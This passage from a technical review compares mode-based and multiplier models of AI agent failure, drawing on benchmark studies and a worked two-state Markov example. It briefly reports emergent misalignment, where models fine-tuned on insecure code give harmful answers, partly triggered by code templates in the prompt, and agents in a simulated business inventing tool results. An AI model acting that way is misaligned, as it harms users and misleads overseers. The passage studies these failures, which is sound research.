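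The form of the answer also matters. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that, in a preliminary test, several models had very high accuracy when asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of its 32,767 moves.

Language models do not fail abruptly on every task. In *BeyondBench* (2025), accuracy on arithmetic and sorting fell linearly as problems grew, while accuracy on Sudoku dropped from 80–90% on a 16-cell grid to under 10% on an 81-cell grid. The grids differ so much in size that these results fit a steady decline as well as a sudden drop, though *BeyondBench* also reports a threshold for Sudoku after adjusting for the number of reasoning steps.

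Later models have moved some of the thresholds. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely at the fourth level of its Hanoi puzzles. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level, and none passed the fifth.

Even a real, sudden drop in performance between two puzzle sizes is weak evidence that a model switches between regimes. The two sizes are different tasks, so the drop may only mean that the model can solve one and not the other. In COCOM's terms, that is a limit of competence rather than a loss of control.

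### Success against task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely used evidence of gradual decline. It measures each task by the time a skilled person needs for it, then fits a curve to an agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through one half. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to:

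success rate = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^β)

The exponent β sets how steeply success falls. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, as about 55 minutes for 50% success and 20 minutes for 80%. These two values imply a β of about 1.4 and the following curve:

| Time a skilled person needs | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 91% |
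| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 50% |
| 110 minutes | 28% |
| 220 minutes | 13% |

The decline looks smooth partly because this formula can't produce a jump. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tried a more flexible curve that only has to fall as tasks get longer. But any such curve averages over many tasks, and repeated runs of a single task usually end the same way. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So the average falls smoothly mostly because agents can do fewer of the longer tasks, and much less because they become unreliable at each one.

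How the risk of failure changes within a task is also disputed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's risk of failure might be constant for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. In February 2026 he concluded instead that the risk declines as a task goes on.

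Zhao shows that the curve cannot support either conclusion. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves every 10 minutes on half of its tasks and every 100 minutes on the rest. About 28% of its attempts fail in the first 10 minutes, but of those that survive to 100 minutes, only 7% fail in the next 10. The risk seems to decline, though it is constant within each task, because nearly all attempts at the hard tasks have already failed.

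Repeated runs offer a way around this. In Zhao's model, if the risk of failure is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. If the risk rises during a task, the two short runs should both succeed more often than the long run does. METR's first public release of individual runs points to a rising risk for each of the five strongest models. In the second release, the main analysis gives the same result for nine of the ten strongest, but for none of them when Zhao uses only tasks on which METR timed people directly. The argument also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and METR never gave agents the same task at two lengths. A rising risk is as compatible with slowly accumulating errors as with a switch between regimes.

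*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length and found that success fell geometrically, as it would if each step had a fixed chance of failing. With 95% reliability per step, for example, an agent would succeed 66% of the time over 8 steps and 19% over 32. The rate of decline depended on the type of task almost as much as on the model.

### Restarting runs that failed

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether individual runs fail suddenly by restarting agents from points inside their own failed runs. They ran an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, eight times on each of 150 software bugs. It fixed 77 of them every time and 28 never. The researchers took 47 failed runs from the 21 bugs that the model fixed between two and six times. They restored the exact state of the computer at many points in each run and let the agent continue,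 for an average of more than 300 continuations per run. The share of continuations that succeeded gives the agent's chance of success at each point.

A failure counted as a cliff if the largest drop accounted for at least half of the total loss, and as an erosion otherwise. There were 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, there were 20 cliffs and 40 erosions, so about a third of the failures were sudden in both cases.

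In one cliff, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a file search led it to the wrong part of a plotting library. The largest drop typically came about a quarter of the way through a run, often while the agent was still reading files, and usually at the step where it adopted a wrong diagnosis. A median of six steps later, the run passed a point after which the researchers could be 95% confident that its chance of success was below 15%.

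These drops are hard to spot by reading a transcript. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each transcript, but the chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. An analyst who reads an agent's record to find a change of mode could easily pick the wrong step too.

The experiment is a limited test for regimes because it included only failed runs. The chance of success therefore had to reach zero by the end, and the researchers could not observe an agent that went wrong and recovered. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found such recoveries in 71% of coding agents' successful runs. The drops are also uncertain. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure identified the exact decisive step only 28% of the time.

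An agent's chance of success can also drop suddenly without a rise in its error rate. An agent that has settled on the wrong file may still test each change and follow its plan, making no more slips per step than before. The Halden crews with the misleading valve indicator were in a similar position. To tell a lasting mistake from a loss of control, an analyst would need the error rate on later steps, counting a step as an error only if it didn't make sense given what the agent believed.

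Other failures do look like a loss of control. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. Failures typically began when an agent misjudged its situation, for example by believing an order had already arrived, and then went into loops or gave up the task. Even the most capable model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed this way in some runs, and the breakdowns did not coincide with the model's memory filling up. Khanal and colleagues call the change from coherent but wrong work to looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results a "meltdown". They detect it by measuring how disordered the agent's sequence of tool requests becomes within a moving window. This kind of failure best fits the definition of a regime because the behaviour after the change differs in kind and lasts.

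### Conversations that go wrong

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. The models performed 39% worse on average when they received a request over several turns than when they received it all at once.

The researchers split this loss into two parts. Aptitude is how well a model does in its best conversations, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst ones. According to *SeDT* (2026), aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. With those changes, a model that had scored 90 in its best conversations and 60 in its worst would score about 76 and 12.

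The wider gap suggests that some conversations stay on course and others do not, because a decline that affected all conversations equally would have lowered both scores by similar amounts. Laban and colleagues conclude that models that take a wrong turn get lost and do not recover. But the gap doesn't prove there are two groups, because the scores could also be spread evenly between 12 and 76.

Errors can also lead to more errors, much as lost time leads to more lost time in COCOM. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate per step in models that answer directly. Qwen3 stayed relatively stable up to turn 100 when it reasoned before answering, so this weakness may be fading in newer models.

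Models still perform worse in conversation. In *Stop Listening to Me!*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions, presenting the possible answers one after another. This reduced both accuracy and models' willingness to withhold an answer when the suggestion was wrong, by up to 30% on average and 65% in some models. Models that had first declined to answer later accepted wrong suggestions almost as often as correct ones.

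### Longer contexts

Many researchers have found that accuracy declines as the context grows. Eliav gave five models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of invented facts about a fictional universe. All five recalled the facts almost perfectly up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of them from plain text and over 80% from the other three formats. Claude Sonnet 5 still recalled between 67% and 87% at 512,000 tokens, depending on the format.

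Models also refused to answer more often as the context grew. When the question contained a false claim, Claude Haiku refused 0% of the time at 2,000 tokens, 14% at 16,000, 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000. The increase is large, but the context grew eightfold and then fourfold between the first three tests, so a gradual rise would look equally steep.

Length alone may matter less than what the context contains. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of reasoning puzzles with unrelated ones, from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.5 lost 2.2 percentage points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.6, and neither loss was statistically significant. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open models and found that neutral filler did little harm to most of them, while a single statement that contradicted the correct one multiplied the prediction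 error by 9 to 110. Many of Eliav's invented entities have similar attributes, so his models faced competing facts as well as a long text. A multiplier model should therefore give more weight to contradictions in the context than to its length.

Models can also follow a standing instruction less often as a conversation gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Over the same turns, it always obeyed an instruction to include an incident number. Some of the 12 models tested showed no decline. The averages fall steadily, but a single conversation may switch abruptly. Once a model has used bullet points, its earlier answers serve as examples, so it may well keep using them for the rest of the conversation.

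### Changes of character

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also measured whether a model keeps the helpful, professional character that developers train into it. The paper tracked the activations of Qwen 3 32B along a direction that corresponds to this character. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The model stayed close to its normal character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in conversations about therapy or the nature of AI. These results are averages over many conversations, so they can't show whether a single conversation drifts gradually or jumps.

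*ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models through long coding sessions. Some models' character changed almost immediately, others' changed after tens of steps, and one model's hardly changed. Software often shortens an agent's history to save space, but across 169 such events the model's character did not measurably recover. A single reminder of its role largely restored it. A lasting change that can be reversed abruptly resembles a regime, but a change in tone is not a failure and does not necessarily raise the failure rate on the task.

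A behaviour can seem to switch even when its cause builds up steadily. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model's behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate in its context. As a simplified example, suppose a model starts with a 2% chance of copying a pattern, and each example adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds. If the chance reaches 50% after eight examples, it is 27% after six and 73% after ten, so almost half of the change happens over four examples. Tests at four and twelve examples would seem to show a switch between two states.

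### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model further on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. For example, models trained on insecure computer code sometimes give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises experiments in which this tendency appeared within a narrow window of training steps. In one experiment, behaviour changed well after the size of the training updates peaked, so the peak could serve as an early warning.

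This change is abrupt, but it happens during training, so an analyst rating an agent's conditions would see it as a difference between two versions of a model. In CREAM's terms it is a change in training, and the agent can't switch into or out of it during a run.

Small features of the prompt can change how often some of these models fail. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures containing insecure code and then asked it ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The model gave misaligned answers more often when the prompt also contained a template for a web program, and somewhat more often when it only mentioned a Python programmer. The higher rate would count as a regime only if it continued after the template was gone. Testing that would require a conversation in which the template appears once and the later questions have nothing to do with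 code.

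## When would a mode-based model of AI failure beat a multiplier model?

A mode-based model is worth its extra complexity when an agent's periods of poor performance persist and the question depends on how failures cluster within a run. An analyst who only wants an average failure rate can use a multiplier model, which needs far fewer numbers.

### The two models written out

For a single step of an agent's run, the multiplier model is:

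P(failure) = base rate × factor for condition 1 × factor for condition 2 × …

The mode-based model is:

P(failure) = sum over the modes of P(mode given the conditions) × P(failure given the mode)

The mode-based formula, which Bayesian versions of CREAM also use, doesn't show how long an agent stays in a mode. Modeling that requires a Markov chain, which gives the chance of moving from each mode to every other mode at the next step. These chances don't depend on earlier modes, but conditions can raise or lower them.

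A multiplier model can also let an agent's risk change over time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) ran agents for up to 20 steps and modelled when each one first made a claim, which ended its episode. Each experimental condition multiplies the odds of a claim by a fixed factor, so the probability can't exceed 1. Each step also has its own base rate, so the risk can rise or fall during an episode. But the model gives any two agents at the same step under the same conditions the same risk, whatever happened earlier in their runs.

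Many established models are similar to mode-based models. Multi-state reliability models give a machine several levels of performance between working and broken. In a Markov-modulated failure process, failures arrive at a rate that depends on the current state of a Markov chain. In a hidden Markov model, the analyst can't observe the state and infers it from the outcomes. Economists use regime-switching models for economies that alternate between growth and recession.

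Modes don't always improve predictions. *Predictive Models for Time to Fail with Multiple Causes* (2026) models machines that make plastic bottles and run either with or without an alert. Its mode-based model predicted about as well as the Cox model, a standard multiplier model for time until failure, but was easier to interpret.

### An agent with two states

Suppose the agent looking for the payment fault makes a wrong request at 1 step in 1,000 when it is in a good state and at 1 step in 5 when it is in a bad one. At each step, it has a 0.005 chance of entering the bad state and a 0.1 chance of leaving it. The run continues after a failure.

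The agent stays in the good state for 200 steps on average and in the bad state for 10, so it spends 10/210, or 4.8%, of its steps in the bad state. Its average failure rate is 0.952 × 0.001 + 0.048 × 0.2 = 0.0105. About 91% of its failures happen in the bad state.

To find the chance of a run with no failures, let G(n) be the chance that the next n steps are all clean if the first of them is in the good state, and B(n) the same chance if it is in the bad state:

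G(n) = 0.999 × [0.995 × G(n−1) + 0.005 × B(n−1)]

B(n) = 0.8 × [0.1 × G(n−1) + 0.9 × B(n−1)]

Both start from G(0) = B(0) = 1. After 100 steps, G is 0.64 and B is 0.19, so a run that starts at a random moment has a 0.62 chance of having no failures. If failures were independent and occurred at the average rate of 0.0105 per step, the chance would be 0.9895^100 = 0.35.

Because 91% of failures happen in the bad state and the agent rarely leaves it at once, the step after a failure is in the bad state with probability 0.82. That step fails with probability 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.001 = 0.16, nearly 16 times the average rate. The risk then falls to 0.067 ten steps after the failure, 0.029 after twenty and 0.011 after fifty.

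An analyst who assumes that failures are independent will therefore underestimate how often the agent completes a run without failing. The analyst will also underestimate how often failures coincide, as with the operator's good and bad shifts. If failures were independent, two in a row would occur at about 1 step in 9,000, but with the two-state agent they occur at about 1 in 580.

The two models also differ in how a restart affects failures. In the mode-based model, if someone could return the agent to the good state after each failure, perhaps by restarting it with a clean context, the average gap between failures would grow from 95 steps to 223. In a multiplier model, a restart has no effect unless it changes one of the conditions.

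*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a model with a third state for failures that end the run. In this model, an error contaminates the run, and the agent then either recovers or fails for good. Suppose a contaminated run has a 0.02 chance per step of failing for good. If the chance of recovery is 0.1 per step, about one contamination in six is fatal. If better checking doubles the chance of recovery, the fraction falls to about one in eleven. An agent that doesn't notice its errors has little chance of recovering from them, even if it rarely makes any.

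### Why averages can't separate the models

Suppose a broken tool either makes the agent enter the bad state twice as often or makes each bad spell last twice as long.

| Situation | Average failure rate | Chance of 100 clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0105 | 0.62 |
| Enters the bad state twice as often | 0.0191 | 0.43 |
| Stays in the bad state twice as long | 0.0191 | 0.56 |
| Independent failures at the same average rate | 0.0191 | 0.15 |

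A multiplier model would give the broken tool the same factor, 1.8, in each of the last three rows and match the average exactly. Only the pattern of failures within runs distinguishes the agents in these rows.

Experiments that combine conditions are a little more informative, because the multiplier model predicts that the conditions' effects multiply. If they don't, the multiplier model is wrong, but that doesn't establish the mode-based model, because the effects might add instead, as some studies of human error suggest.

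### Clusters of failures

The most direct evidence of modes is a failure rate that rises after a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. A lasting bad state would produce this pattern, though two other causes would too.

Differences in difficulty can make failures cluster. An agent that fails its first edit is more likely to be working on a hard bug, and so more likely to fail again. Difficulty can also vary within a task. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps. If those steps are next to each other, failures cluster even when the agent's state hasn't changed. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish difficulty from a change in state, because hard steps cause failures at the same place in every run, while an agent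 that switches states at random fails in different places.

The other cause is the failure itself, which stays in the context and may lead the agent to repeat it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that mistakes planted in a model's history also led to further mistakes, even in larger models. Planted mistakes would not affect a hidden state that only causes mistakes, so such a state would not explain this result. An autoregressive model, in which the chance of failure depends directly on earlier outcomes, could describe the effect.

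### How long bad spells last

A Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities implies a particular distribution of bad-spell lengths. In the example, 10% of spells last only one step, 35% last more than ten and 12% last more than twenty. If most spells were about the same length, a Markov renewal model would fit better because it allows any distribution of lengths.

These lengths are hard to measure from failures alone, because 29% of the bad spells in the example contain no failures. The analyst needs another marker, such as skipped checks.

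Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, fit Markov chains to records of agents' steps, which they sort into types such as planning, tool calls and retries. They test whether the next step depends only on the current one. In 15 artificial sets of records, the next step also depended on the step before the current one. Comparing how long successful runs took detected this in none of the 15 sets, while comparing chains with shorter and longer memories detected it in all of them. A model can therefore reproduce how long runs take and still misrepresent how each step depends on earlier ones. Tran-Truong and Le tested their method on controlled records, not on raw benchmark runs.

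### Two-peaked results

Repeated runs of one task split into two groups if the agent's states last much longer than a run. A 100-step run averages 0.1 failures if it stays in the good state and 20 if it stays in the bad state.

A single peak in the distribution of failures per run doesn't rule out modes. In the example, bad spells are too short to produce a second peak, so most runs have no failures and the rest form a long tail. Runs with at least one failure have 2.8 on average, compared with 1.6 if failures were independent, and the variance in failures per run is 3.8 instead of 1.04.

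Two peaks can also appear without modes. In METR's data, repeated runs of a task all end the same way far more often than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain this without any switching between modes. In their model, each pairing of an AI and a task has its own fixed chance of success, drawn from a distribution that can put many of the chances near 0 or 1. Given that chance, the runs are independent.

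*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) sorts tasks by whether repeated runs always succeed, always fail or give mixed results. On tasks that always fail, the agent consistently takes a wrong path. On mixed tasks, runs differ most in how closely they follow the standard path to a solution, apparently because random sampling sometimes leads the agent away from it. Switches between states can explain different outcomes only on mixed tasks, so researchers should look for them there.

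Tran-Truong and Le suggest a quick test for hidden differences between runs, which compares how often several runs all succeed with how often they would if the runs were independent. If they all succeed more often than that, the chance of success varies. The test can't show whether it varies between tasks or between states of the agent unless the experimenter repeats a single task.

### Slow recovery

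The models differ most clearly when a condition changes during a run. Suppose an experimenter breaks one of the agent's tools at step 20 and repairs it at step 40. In a multiplier model, the failure rate returns to its old value immediately after the repair. In the two-state example, 35% of the agents that were in the bad state at the time of the repair are still in it ten steps later, and 12% after twenty steps. The experimenter would compare the agents whose tool was repaired with agents at the same step whose tool never broke.

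Slow recovery can also come from text left in the context. Woo and colleagues found, for example, that the record of a failed request could make small models repeat the request. An analyst who treats this text as a condition can reproduce the slow recovery with a multiplier model. Modes are most useful when the agent's memory of earlier trouble affects its work but nobody can measure that memory directly.

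### A hidden Markov model of Claude and GPT-5.2

The HIP-LLM method, which estimates failure probabilities for language models, assumes that outcomes are independent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) extended it with hidden states in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark tasks, with all the reasoning tasks in one conversation and all the coding tasks in another. They fitted hidden-state models with one to four states, where one state means no modes, to the first 70% of each series. They then scored each hidden-state model by the probability it gave to the remaining outcomes.

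The table compares a one-state model with a three-state model. Scores closer to zero are better, and the last column shows how many times more probable the better model made the remaining outcomes.

| Series | One state | Three states | Better model, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.43 | −72.22 | Three states, 1.2 times |
| Claude, coding | −21.54 | −23.05 | One state, 4.5 times |
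| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.20 | −70.38 | One state, 1.2 times |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.63 | −25.36 | Three states, 1.3 times |

Three of the four comparisons are practically ties, and the fourth favours a single state. The method can find modes when they exist. On artificial data with persistent states, the hidden Markov model scored about 21 points better than the model that assumes independence.

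The three states fitted to Claude's reasoning tasks look like regimes, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16% and average stays of about 45, 21 and 16 tasks. But when Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues shuffled the outcomes, which removes any real persistence, the estimated reliability fell only from 0.893 to 0.889.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that assuming independence may make reliability estimates overconfident, because the hidden Markov model gives wider uncertainty intervals. This is plausible, since clustered failures carry less information than independent ones. But shuffling, which should have removed any widening due to persistence, made the interval slightly wider, from 0.218 to 0.228. On artificial data without modes, the hidden Markov model's interval was nearly six times as wide as the independence model's. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from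 fitting more states. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, because benchmark tasks in a fixed order are not real conversations.

### What a constant hazard can show

The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If it is constant, as Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, each agent has a half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(task length / half-life)

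This formula has one parameter for each agent, while METR's curve has two. It implies that, compared with the tasks an agent completes half the time, tasks must be about a third as long for 80% success (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32) and about 1/70 as long for 99% success.

A constant hazard implies that a model's 80% success horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or about three times shorter. Ord used METR's figures at the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 for 50%, which give a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. The figures in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, 20 and 55 minutes, give 0.36, which is above the prediction. Across models, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

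People's success rates also depart from the formula. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would put their success rate at 6% for 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data combine people of different ability.

His later change of mind rests on a second parameter, k, which lets the hazard fall (k below 1) or rise (k above 1):

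success rate = 0.5^((task length / 50% horizon)^k)

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis that put k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would reach 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds if k is 1, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k at about 0.6, and the two differ by a factor of about 20 on the 99% horizon. Ord therefore calls these horizons deeply uncertain.

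The falling hazard may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. Zhao checks for this by comparing an agent's 80% horizon with its 50% horizon on METR's curve. If the ratio is below a quarter, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. In Zhao's model, the ratio can exceed a quarter only if that hazard rises.

Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how often four runs of a task all succeed. If every task had a constant hazard, the task length at which this happens half the time would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. The measured length was about 1/2.3 of the horizon in one METR release and 1/2.4 in the other, which points to a rising hazard. Correlation between runs would have the same effect, for example if researchers launched them together on a faulty server. Zhao compared runs from the same batch with runs from different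 batches and found no clear excess correlation, but the test would usually miss a modest one.

Even a perfect measurement of the hazard would not show whether an agent has modes. In the two-state example, the hazard can rise or fall depending on how the run starts:

| How the run starts | Chance of failing at step 1 | Chance of failing at step 11, if the first ten were clean |
|---|---|---|
| In the good state | 0.001 | 0.0044 |
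| At a random moment | 0.0105 | 0.0048 |

A fresh agent's hazard starts low, because the agent has had no time to enter the bad state, and then rises. If observation starts at a random moment, the hazard falls, because ten steps without a failure make it unlikely that the agent is in the bad state. Both hazards settle at about 0.0045, so the hazard looks constant over a long run. An exponential curve fits the time to the first failure well, even though the agent fails 200 times as often in the bad state as in the other.

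### What the modes cost

A multiplier model with nine conditions needs ten numbers, a base failure rate and one factor for each condition. A mode-based model with four modes needs four failure rates and twelve probabilities of moving between modes, or 16 numbers, before it includes any conditions. If each condition affects every move, nine conditions add 108 factors. Allowing only moves between neighbouring modes halves this to 54, and nearly all the moves in Stanton and colleagues' experiment were of this kind.

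Estimating these numbers takes many runs. The agent in the example enters the bad state about once every 210 steps, so a record of 10,000 steps contains only about 48 bad spells. Dividing the record between several conditions would leave a handful of spells for each.

The analyst or the software must also detect the mode. This is fairly easy in the example because the failure rates are far apart. After a single failure, there is a 91% chance that the agent is in the bad state, and ten steps without a failure reduce this to 9%. If the bad state's failure rate were only five times the good state's, there would be an 80% chance after a failure that the agent was in the good state. Modes that similar would be hard to detect, and detecting them would be of little use.

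A multiplier model is usually enough when an agent does many short tasks, each with a fresh context, because nothing carries over from one task to the next. Its best-known defect is that it can produce probabilities above 1, but this is fixed if the conditions multiply the odds instead of the probability. For long runs, the more serious defect is that it ignores what carries over from one step to the next.

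### Multipliers inside modes

The two models can also be combined. Hollnagel's simplified version of CREAM multiplies a task's nominal failure probability by a factor that depends on the mode. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give every type of task its own success rate in each state. An agent can then be worse at one type of task than another in every state, which CREAM's basic method doesn't allow.

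A fuller hybrid would let the conditions act both on the failures within a mode and on the moves between modes:

odds of failure = base odds for the task × factor for the mode × factors for the conditions

odds of entering the bad state = base odds × factors for the conditions

A condition's effect on the average failure rate can depend heavily on whether it changes the failure rate within a state or the chance of entering a worse one. Suppose unclear error messages triple the failure rate in the good state, from 0.001 to 0.003. The average rate rises by only 18%, because most failures happen in the bad state. If the messages instead triple the chance of entering the bad state, the average rate becomes 2.6 times as high. An experimenter could distinguish these two effects by giving some agents clear messages and others unclear ones. Unclear messages would cause more isolated failures if they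 act within the good state, and more clusters of failures if they push agents into the bad one.
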